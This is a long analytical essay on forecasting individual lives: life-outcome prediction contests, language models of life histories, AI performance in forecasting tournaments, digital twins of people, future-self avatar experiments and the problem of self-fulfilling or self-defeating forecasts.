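### A forecast that depends on deliberation

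Predictions based on a single question about whether and when people intended to have children had an F1 score of 0.64. Only 38% of the survey entries scored higher, although they could use years of answers about health, work, personality and relationships. Two of the strongest models performed substantially worse when the researchers retrained them without the answers about intentions.

The best forecasts of whether people would have a child used their stated intentions as an input, and many people who say they intend to have a child soon have already thought about their relationship, money and work. A woman who asked such a system whether she would have a child would largely get back her own intention, adjusted for the chance that it would not work out. If she were undecided, the system would lack its most useful information when she most wanted help. If people waited for a forecast instead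 of thinking about whether they wanted children, their stated intentions would become a worse guide to what they would do.

This argument has limits. The register models reached 0.59 without any information about intentions, not far below the adjusted survey score of 0.63. Much of what people intend can apparently be inferred from what they have already done, although people may marry or move to a larger home because they have thought about having children. Some people state an intention because others expect it of them, without having thought much about it. The contest shows that asking people what they plan improves forecasts of this decision, but it cannot show how much deliberation went into their answers.

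It is also the only one of these studies that allows a comparison with people's own expectations. The best model beat the intention question by 0.12, so a machine can improve on what people say they will do, though this model needed their answers to do so.

### Predicting the next event

In *LifeSentence*, the most ambitious of the 2026 studies, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whole lives. They took a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and trained it further on the histories of people in a long-running German household survey. They wrote each history as a series of events in ordinary language, such as leaving school, starting work as a nurse or having a first child. The model had already learned how an apprenticeship relates to a vocational certificate, so it did not have to learn this from the survey. The full dataset covered 65,606 people, and the researchers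 kept a fifth of them for testing.

In the main test, the language model received a person's history up to a random point and predicted the next event and the person's age when it happened. It got the event right in 61.6% of cases, and both the event and the age right in 35.3%. The figures for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, were 58.2% and 15.0%. The language model's advantage was mainly in timing. When it predicted the right event, its estimate of the age was off by an average of 1.15 years, compared with 1.78 for XGBoost.

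These figures look much better than an R-squared of 0.03, but they come from a different task. The model predicted which of 20 types of event would come next, given that one of them did. Some events follow almost automatically from earlier ones. For example, people who start military service normally finish it. The researchers also assigned retirement at 67 to anyone without a record of retiring earlier, and this rule made some retirements predictable.

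The model was least accurate for people in their twenties, the age at which many choose a career or a partner. At its lowest, it predicted both the event and the age correctly only about a quarter of the time. In another test, the researchers inserted an event from somebody else's life into a person's history and measured how often the model identified it. It identified 93.9% of these events, but marriages and divorces were the hardest to detect because they fit plausibly into so many lives. Predictions seem to be weakest for the kinds of events people deliberate about most.

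Liu and colleagues also had the model write out the rest of a person's recorded life, which covered 23 years on average. Turning the model's version into the real one took about eight changes, such as adding or removing an event, compared with 20 or more for other neural networks. But the model produces a single future without a reliable probability, and a person making an expected-value calculation like the one for job A needs to know how likely a good fit is. Liu and colleagues consider estimates of uncertainty essential before anyone uses such a model for individuals.

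Language models do not always predict much better than simpler methods. Stark, Sopasakis and colleagues (2025), in *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility*, wrote out the register histories of almost 7 million Swedes as text and predicted who would move to another municipality within four years. A simple regression identified 72% of the people who moved, and 31% of those it picked out did move. A language model identified fewer of the movers (59%), but 43% of those it picked out did move. Its F1 score for movers, which combines these two measures, was about 0.49, compared with 0.43 for the regression. They used a very small language model and did not tune it, so a stronger one might do better.

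### Irreducible error and learning error

Two different things can make a prediction wrong, and they call for different remedies. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate them by considering people who look exactly alike in the data. If $X$ stands for everything recorded about a person, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat{f}(X)$ for the model's prediction, then

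$$\underbrace{E\big[(Y - \hat{f}(X))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}} = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat{f}(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Suppose three children have identical records but grade averages of 2, 3 and 4. A model has to make the same prediction for all three, and the best one is their average, 3. The squared errors are then 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. This is the *irreducible error*, which no method can remove without more information. If the model predicts 2.5 instead, the average rises to 0.92. The extra 0.25 is *learning error*, which a better method or more examples could remove.

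Irreducible error is defined relative to a given set of data, so adding a fact that distinguishes the three children would reduce it. To see what the data had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families from the Fragile Families study, deliberately including many children whose grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted. The main interviewers knew neither the predicted nor the actual grades, which reduced the risk that they would look for an explanation.

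Some children's lives changed after the data ended at age nine. Bella had been a cheerful child in a stable family, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school, and during the term used to measure his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15. His mother then banned him from working downstairs, and his grades recovered.

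In other cases, the relevant facts existed by age nine, but the survey had not recorded them or had recorded them too crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents took her and her mother in. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out.

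These stories are plausible explanations, but they do not prove what caused the grades. Many children lose a parent and stay in school. The 40 families, many of them selected because the model failed on them, also do not show how common each source of error is. They do show why collecting more data is not a complete solution, since no survey at age nine could have recorded where Charles would sit six years later.

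More detailed data can also make learning harder. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost no two people in the data will match on every variable, so a model has to generalise from people who are only somewhat alike. Adding data about the neighbours, the grandparents and the basement would reduce irreducible error but give the model even more to learn.

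In the Dutch contest, missing information seems to have been the larger problem. Once the register model had about 100,000 examples, adding millions more barely helped. Very different methods reached similar scores, and the five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 score somewhat, from 0.63 to 0.68, among people for whom both were available.

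### AI forecasts of public events

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting events in the news. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, or bots, compete on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters on 99 questions from early 2026. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the score is

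$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right)$$

A negative score means that the professionals did better. The bots averaged −1.25, about the score for giving a 79% chance to an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 80%. The difference was too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20, which is like giving 65% instead of 80%.

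Metaculus found that the human professionals still did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, although the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals also individually outscored every bot.

A few months later, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and AI. AI systems took first, second and fifth place on September 5th, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That summer, Scott Alexander had reported on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours on it. But luck plays a large part in a single cup, and the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

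In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the leading AI systems were probably as good as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, pointed out that on questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters received the market's current price, and none of the 527 tested by August had reliably beaten it. If humans and AI both stay close to that price, similar scores reveal little about their own forecasting ability.

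By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI systems as equal to or better than top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but not on conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts thought it still trailed the top superforecasters on them. Someone deciding whether to emigrate also faces a conditional question, because they need to predict how their life would go if they left.

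### Why public events differ from private lives

Scores like these rank forecasters against each other, while R-squared measures how close predictions come to the truth. An AI system could match the best human at predicting divorces even if both were usually wrong. Both kinds of measure matter to the argument about displacement. A couple might have reason to prefer the machine's estimate to their own if it predicts better than they do, but only an accurate forecast that strongly favoured one outcome would settle whether they should marry.

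Public events also leave far more evidence than events in private life. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) attributes AI's success mainly to the speed and breadth of its research. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for another, about the Pope's travels. No public source reported that Charles had moved to the basement. Most tournament questions resolve within months, whereas the Fragile Families predictions covered six years.

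### Is there a ceiling near human performance?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple tools. They argue that such events have a high "irreducible error" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten) and that humans already predict them almost as accurately as possible. They mean randomness in the events themselves, whereas Lundberg and colleagues use the term for whatever a particular dataset leaves unexplained.

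Nearly everyone would agree that prediction has some limit. Weather forecasts, for example, lose their value after about 15 days because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow. People disagree about whether good human forecasters have nearly reached the limit for elections and wars.

There is some evidence that forecasts are already close to the limit of their accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-authored, in which prediction markets' errors were only 3% smaller than a simple statistical model's for sports, and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. If the knowledge of many motivated people helps so little, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

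Alexander replies that sport is a poor guide because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, and nobody would watch a game with a certain winner. By a standard measure of error, professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on uninformed guesses by about three times as much as the markets did in the sports data. He also points to Samotsvety, a forecasting team that has consistently beaten ordinary superforecasters, which suggests that ordinary superforecasters had not reached the limit.

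Alexander estimates how far AI might go on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. AI would score 56 if it improved on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, and 65 if the gain were as large as Samotsvety's. These are rough analogies, and they work only if there is room for another gain of the same size, which Kapoor and Narayanan dispute. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70%.

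Samotsvety's record also fits Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction better than it might seem, because they compare AI with trained teams as well as individuals. The results so far cannot settle the matter, because the bots' rise from −20 to −1.25 took them roughly to the professionals' level, as both sides expected. Kapoor and Narayanan would be wrong if the bots went on to beat teams of professionals by a wide margin over several seasons.

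Either outcome would have limited implications for private lives. In the Dutch contest, the best survey score was 0.76 and the estimated ceiling was at least 0.86, so the models could still improve somewhat before reaching the limit set by chance. Even if AI became far better than humans at forecasting elections, predicting the course of a marriage would still require information that the couple might not have given to anyone.

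### Which methods and data remain untested

The Dutch entries date from 2024, and Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods available when they began. They name several newer approaches that they did not test, including TabPFN, a model trained on many tables of data that can make predictions from a new table with little adjustment. The language models in the Dutch, Swedish and German studies were also much smaller or older than the best systems of late 2026. None of these studies gave a person's records to a forecasting system like those in the Metaculus Cup, which can investigate a case at length and compare several lines of reasoning.

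Better methods would mainly reduce learning error. Reducing irreducible error requires information that existing datasets lack. The data in the Dutch contest excluded medical treatment and genetics, and included little on everyday social interactions. Sivak and colleagues think adding such data could help, but warn that each factor usually has a small effect. None of these studies used the messages, emails and conversations with AI assistants that Alexander imagines a couple sharing before they marry. A system with access to them could also ask questions, as the interviewers did with Lola and Hennessey. A model that imitates the person's answers might fill some gaps, if the imitation is accurate enough.

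All of these tests also compared predictions with events that had already happened, so nobody could have changed what they did in response to a forecast. Existing results therefore don't show how accurate the models would be once people started using them.

Frequently updated forecasts would help with some decisions. A system that received Charles's schoolwork every week could have detected that his grades were slipping within the term, even though no model could have foreseen it when he was nine. Updates are useful when a person can easily change her mind, as with a course or a savings plan. When she is deciding whether to marry or have a child, the most important forecast is the one she has before she commits, when it must cover the longest period for which there is no data yet.

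## How well can a simulation stand in for a person?

The models that forecast grades and births used facts about people, but nobody could ask them how a person would feel about something new. A digital twin, which simulates a particular person, should be able to answer such questions. If it answered as the real person would, a system could ask it about a job offer or a move abroad, and the person might not have to think it through herself. Researchers have tested more than 3,000 twins against the people they imitate, mostly on surveys and short experiments. Twins can match a population's average answers quite well but still predict an individual's answers poorly.

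### How researchers build a digital twin

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on social issues, using questions from an existing research project and making up follow-up questions as they spoke. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes to subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five social science experiments. Two weeks later, they answered again so that the researchers could measure how consistent they were.

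To make a twin, the researchers put a person's interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. This method, called conditioning, leaves the model unchanged. The alternative, fine-tuning, alters the model's internal settings by training it further on examples. Either way, the researchers then ask the twin questions the real person has already answered, without showing it those answers, and count how often its answers match the person's.

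Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. The transcripts still contained explicit answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the simulations' accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

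### What "85% accurate" means

In 2024 the team reported that the interview-based twins were 85% accurate on the General Social Survey. The figure is a *normalised* accuracy, which allows for the fact that people don't always repeat their own answers:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{how often the twin matches the person's first answers}}{\text{how often the person's second answers match the first}}$$

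The twins matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own, which is different from getting 85% of the answers right. Register and colleagues cite the result as evidence that digital life models may be feasible. They describe 85% as comparable to people's own consistency, but a twin that matched that consistency would score 100% on this measure.

Park and colleagues revised the study in November 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. The table gives each of their raw figures, followed by that figure divided by the participants' average consistency.

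| Basis of the answer | Matches the person | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned on both, plus other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

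Every method looks good in the last column because giving everybody the most common answer scores 75% without any knowledge of the individual. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency a twin closes. A twin built from the interview closes half the gap, and one built from the interview and survey together closes two-thirds. This improvement reflects real information about individuals, hardly any of which came from the demographic facts.

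A simulation can also match a person's answers more often than she repeats them herself. Suppose a woman is torn about a question and says yes eight times out of ten, more or less at random. Her answers on two occasions will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A twin that always said yes would match her 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80 / 0.68, or 118%. That score would not make the twin a better guide to her mind than she is, because the twin leaves out her hesitation, which might be what she most needs to think about.

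### How well twins match individuals

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset for building twins of 2,058 Americans, who each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and habits. The first twins built from it were about 72% accurate. After normalisation the figure was 88%, close to that for the interviews.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University, then gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of misinformation, and compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. If a person chose 5 on a 1-to-7 scale and the twin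 chose 6, the gap was one-sixth of the scale and the accuracy was 0.83.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the simulated twins hundreds of a person's own answers hardly improved their accuracy. It did more to improve the correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that did. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If both twins answer 3, each is off by one point. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are also each off by one point, but they correctly show which person feels less in control.

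Even so, a correlation of about 0.2 is weak. Squaring it gives 0.04, so the twins could account for about 4% of the variation between people. That is close to the median R-squared of 0.03 that Cantrell and colleagues found when predicting 484 outcomes for American teenagers.

The correlation in the 2024 interview study was much higher, partly because of how the researchers calculated it. For each person, they compared the twin's answers with the person's own across many questions. Nearly everybody agrees more strongly that they love their family than that they enjoy paperwork, so a twin that gave only the average person's answers would still score well. Peng and colleagues compared the twins' answers with people's answers across people, one question at a time, which removes this advantage.

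Some of the failure may lie in the data. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, the decision-tree method that Liu and colleagues had compared with their language model, on the same 500 answers. They also gave it other participants' answers to the new question, which the twins never had. Even with up to 650 participants to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Those 500 answers apparently contain little of what determines how people respond to something new, and if so, a better model would not help much. The researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none exceeded a correlation of 0.232.

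The revised interview study gives a more favourable picture. Peng and colleagues had found that their twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the real people. Park and colleagues found the opposite for twins built from both interviews and surveys, whose answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and the uninformed model's 64%. The Columbia twins were also more accurate for educated, wealthier and politically moderate people. In the revised study, the accuracy gaps by education and income were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people in those groups answered.

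The studies probably disagree in large part because they asked different kinds of questions. The General Social Survey covers religion, family and politics, which people talk about when they tell their life stories. The Columbia studies measured reactions to unfamiliar material. Life in another country would also be unfamiliar, so the Columbia result seems the better guide for someone wondering how she would take to it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, found that many of its models achieved a low average error by staying close to what people in general would answer, which tells a user little about herself.

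### Choices with money at stake

Most of these tests compare a twin's answers with the person's. The economic games in the interview study are closer to real choices because participants could win or lose money, for example by sharing a sum with a stranger or contributing to a common fund.

Here the interviews did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins built from interviews and surveys were wrong by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. People who played again two weeks later differed from their earlier choices by 0.21, so their choices were stable enough to allow better predictions than the twins made. The twins tended to choose what would earn the most money, while the real participants were less calculating.

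Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. The models may also contribute to the mismatch. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark on which language models behaved less like humans after being trained as chat assistants. The Columbia twins also contained knowledge that the people they simulated lacked, and they avoided some common reasoning errors.

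A twin that is more sensible than the person it simulates would be a misleading guide to a life decision. Suppose a man is considering a freelance career that would suit him only if he put money aside for tax. He has never managed to save for more than a month, but his twin might save in every simulated year, and the simulation would then show freelancing going well. His answers in an interview might not reveal the problem, because he may sincerely believe in saving.

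### How well twins match groups

Simulated people can be much more useful for predicting averages than individual behavior. *Position* (2025), a paper defending simulation as a research method, describes a test of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. Given a simple prompt, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after adjustment for measurement error.

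Other tests show that twins can rank effects correctly but get their size wrong. Across the five experiments in the interview study, simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, but the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. Twins built from demographic facts did worse, with effects 8.2 times too large. In the Columbia studies, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers calculate that asking roughly ten randomly chosen people would give an estimate about as good.

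A simulation can also seem more accurate than it is if the model's training data covered the experiment used to test it. In the Columbia studies, digital twins reproduced the result of a famous experiment showing that people tend to stick with the default option, but not the result of a new experiment on the same tendency. The training data probably included descriptions of the famous experiment.

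In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain why digital twins' success at simulating groups is weak evidence that they can simulate individuals. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average and the spread unchanged, even though the answers would no longer be paired with the people they were meant to predict. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and more personal data improved some results but did not reliably allow researchers to survey fewer people.

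Conversely, a twin that always rates things one point too high is inaccurate, but its owner could correct it after answering a few questions herself. A company testing an advertisement may need only an accurate average. But a woman choosing between two jobs could get an average from ordinary statistics, so she would consult a twin only to find out how she differs from that average.

### The parts of a digital life model

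Register and colleagues propose a digital life model that would be more demanding than any of these tests, because a twin would have to keep responding to simulated events as its own attitudes changed.

The simulated mind would be a language model adapted to one person's beliefs, values, personality and past decisions. Besides the interview study, Register and colleagues cite a study in which machine learning predicted people's hypothetical treatment preferences from ordinary personal data more accurately than most human surrogates did. That comparison is relevant to patients who cannot speak for themselves. It is less relevant to people who can still decide for themselves, because they have a better alternative than a relative's guess. Surrogates are also not a demanding standard, since they are wrong about patients' end-of-life preferences in a third or more of cases, according to a review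 cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*.

The model of her circumstances would combine general knowledge, such as how employers behave and how people's values tend to change after they become parents, with information from her, including where she lives, how her relationship is going and which careers are realistic. Register and colleagues think the system could represent the few people who matter most to the decision in some detail, rather than simulate everyone she knows. It could treat everybody else as following typical patterns, as people do when they think about their own futures.

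The forecasting part would run the two together many times. In one run for the applicant considering job A, the firm might shrink in its second year. Her simulated self would look for other work and become warier of risk, which would affect how it responded to the next offer. In another run, the firm might grow and promote her. LifePaths, a Canadian model that simulates education, work, marriage and health for large numbers of invented people, is a precedent, although it was designed to forecast populations.

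The system would then group the simulated lives into a few types and give each a rough likelihood. For each type, it would write an account from the point of view of a future self living that kind of life, explaining how that self's outlook had developed. Register and colleagues suggest starting with careers and education, where data are easier to get. They are more doubtful about simulating the choice of a partner, because the result also depends on the other person's choices.

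Repeated runs can give a false impression of certainty. Suppose job A suits the simulated applicant in 180 of 300 runs. The estimated chance of a good fit is 0.60, and the usual formula for sampling error gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{300}} \approx 0.028$$

so the system might report a range of about 0.54 to 0.66. But this range shows only how precisely the runs have measured the model's own behaviour. If the twin wrongly loves long hours, it will love them in all 300 runs. The real chance could be 0.45, which in the earlier example makes job B the better choice, and another 10,000 runs would only give a more precise version of the wrong answer.

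The simulated futures could also vary too little. In the Columbia studies, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the interview-and-survey twins had the same problem to a lesser degree. Those results concern variation between different people, and no one has measured how much many simulated lives of one person vary. If those lives also varied too little, the model would produce too few of the unusual ones, good and bad, that someone might most want to know about before committing to a choice.

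### Checking a forecast of a life nobody lived

Researchers can easily test a digital twin on a survey by giving the real person the same survey. A digital life model's comparison of two jobs is harder to test, because nobody can observe the person's life in the job she turned down. Even if the model's forecast for the job she took came true, its comparison could still be wrong.

One way round this is to ask people how they would feel about each option, then train and test the model on their answers. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* warns that this risks circularity. People often cannot tell how they will react to something until it happens. If a man is convinced that he would be miserable in a small town but would actually be happy there, a twin that predicts misery will match his answer and pass the test, even though the prediction is wrong.

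The proposed remedy is to add evidence about similar people who went through the experience, including what they expected and how they felt afterwards. A model could then learn, for instance, that people who dread small towns usually dislike them less than they expected. This would remove the circularity, if somebody has recorded both the expectations and the later feelings. But researchers would have to decide who counts as similar and, as in the earlier job example, account for the fact that the people who moved had chosen to.

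Later satisfaction is also an imperfect test, because people can be glad of a decision they would not have made themselves, and the decision itself can change what they prefer. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes self-reinforcing preferences, where people come to favour whatever they chose, and self-negating ones, where they come to wish they had chosen the other option. Suppose a woman would grow attached to whichever country she lived in. A model could correctly predict that she would be glad she emigrated, but that would give her no reason to go, because she would be just as glad if she stayed.

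With some choices, only the people who took one option survive to say whether they chose well. At 12, a British girl, Hannah Jones, refused a heart transplant that her doctors thought she needed to survive. She later changed her mind, and at 18 she said she was glad she had. If she had died without the operation, she could not have said whether refusing had been right. Data on such decisions would therefore over-represent people who accepted treatment.

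*Paediatric Preference Prediction* suggests testing the models first on smaller matters, such as how people react to exam results, the outcome of a job application or minor health news. These tests would be worthwhile because researchers could record a prediction and check it a few weeks later. But the tests would mainly assess how well a model predicts immediate reactions. A model could predict disappointment over an exam very well and still forecast poorly how ten years abroad would change someone's values.

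Lotteries could provide a stronger test of a model's forecasts of average effects. If a university filled some of its places by drawing lots, researchers could use the model to forecast how each applicant would fare if they attended and if they did not, then check the average forecast effect against the actual difference between winners and losers. Because only chance separated the two groups, this check would reveal a systematic error in the forecast effect of attending. But it would not show how a particular loser would have fared at the university.

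### A conversation with a future self

Simulated futures can influence people before anyone has shown that the simulations are accurate. For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, a study led from the MIT Media Lab, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were unsure about an important decision. Most of the decisions were about education, work or moving. Each participant named two options and said which they were leaning towards.

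Participants supplied a photograph, a voice recording and information about their past, their values and the life they hoped for. The system aged the face in the photograph by 30 years, cloned the voice and used a language model to write memories for an older self who had chosen a particular option. Participants then talked to this avatar for about seven to ten minutes. They were randomly assigned to meet an avatar for option A, one for option B, both, or both plus a third for an option C that the system had generated. A fifth group, the control, met no avatars and thought about the decision in their usual way.

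| Avatars | What the researchers counted | With avatars | Control group | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | Switched to either | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | Chose a third option | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

Avatars speaking for one option seem to have moved people towards it, but the evidence is weak. Neither result reaches the conventional threshold of 0.05. For option A, the percentages amount to seven people out of 38, compared with three out of 37. If the avatars had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in six, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. In a separate analysis by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, which adjusted for factors such as age and initial confidence, people who met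 any of the avatars were more likely than the control group to change their minds. This gives some further support, although the result for those who met only A's avatar again narrowly missed the threshold.

The result for the invented option is clearer. If someone was choosing between medicine and engineering and had mentioned a love of teaching, the system might suggest becoming a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the 40 people offered a third option ended up preferring it, whereas only one of the 37 in the control group chose anything other than A or B. This suggests that a machine can affect a decision by adding options, a part of judgement that forecasts do not change. But nobody suggested a third option to the control group, so the result does not show that the aged face and cloned voice made the difference. A single sentence proposing a third option might have worked just as well.

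These results are not evidence that the avatars described the future correctly. The researchers designed every avatar to show how its option could turn out well, and they told participants to treat the conversations as aids to imagination. People shifted towards whichever option the avatar represented. A career service paid by one employer could exploit this by showing customers only a future in which they worked for that employer.

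The trial also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, and those who had changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through. Nobody has yet reported whether they followed through. To test the avatars' accuracy, researchers would have to record what each one said about the participant's career, finances and family, then compare it with what happened. They could check a few claims within a year or two, but the avatars spoke as if from 30 years in the future. Even in the 2050s, researchers could check only the avatar for the option the participant had taken.

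## What happens when people learn what they are predicted to do?

The researchers who tested forecasts of people's grades, births and deaths never told those people the predictions. Someone who consults a forecasting tool does hear the forecast and may act on it, just as some young adults changed their plans after a short talk with a simulated future self. Once a person hears a prediction, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome, and the person's response can make it wrong or make it come true when it otherwise would not have.

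### When an announced forecast can be accurate

Suppose a college uses a model to tell each student how likely she is to drop out. Let $p$ be the risk the college announces and $g(p)$ the student's actual risk after she hears that figure. The forecast is accurate only if

$$g(p) = p$$

Mathematicians call such a value of $p$ a fixed point. Two students might react to bad news in opposite ways. It discourages Ana, so her risk is $g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$, but it makes Beth work harder, so hers is $g(p) = 0.6 - 0.5p$.

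| Announced risk | Ana's actual risk | Beth's actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the college tells Ana that her risk is 0.3, her risk becomes 0.35. If it tells her 0.35 instead, her risk becomes 0.375. Each correction halves the remaining error, so the figures approach 0.4. Beth's figures go 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and so on, overshooting 0.4 each time but also approaching it.

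The college's predictions would look equally accurate for both students, because 40% of the people it told "0.4" would drop out. Yet Ana's risk would have been 0.2 if the college had falsely told her she was safe, and Beth's would have been 0.2 if it had exaggerated her risk. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly concludes, in a much more general setting, that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that influence events and still match the observed frequencies, but that these predictions are not always desirable.

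Some people have more than one fixed point, meaning more than one forecast that would be accurate if they were told it. A couple might ask an AI system how likely they are to divorce. If the figure is below 0.5, they feel reassured and their risk is 0.1. If it is 0.5 or higher, each starts preparing to leave and their risk is 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore both be accurate once announced, and no amount of data about the couple could show which was the right one to announce. Whoever picks the figure is choosing between a low and a high risk of divorce for them, and that choice is a matter of judgement in the sense used here.

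Other people have no fixed point. If an applicant always does the opposite of what she hears, she takes job B when the system predicts job A, and A when it predicts B, so neither prediction is right. Announcing a probability helps only if she reacts gradually. Suppose that after hearing that her probability of taking A is $p$, she takes it with probability $g(p) = 1 - p$. A forecast of 0.5 is then accurate, but correcting the forecast step by step from 0.3 would never reach it, because 0.3 leads to 0.7 and 0.7 leads back to 0.3. If she instead takes B whenever the figure is 0.5 or more and A otherwise, no figure is accurate.

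### Why polls can still be right

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Correcting the forecast for people's reactions did not seem to help, because people would react to the corrected version too. *Reflexive Prediction*, a later article by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, describes how this infinite regress led people to believe that correct public prediction might be impossible.

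In 1954 two papers showed that a public prediction can, in principle, still come true after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. A published poll can move voters towards the leading party (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong these effects are. Simon's result covers both effects, whatever their strength, as long as a tiny change in the published figure never makes the vote jump.

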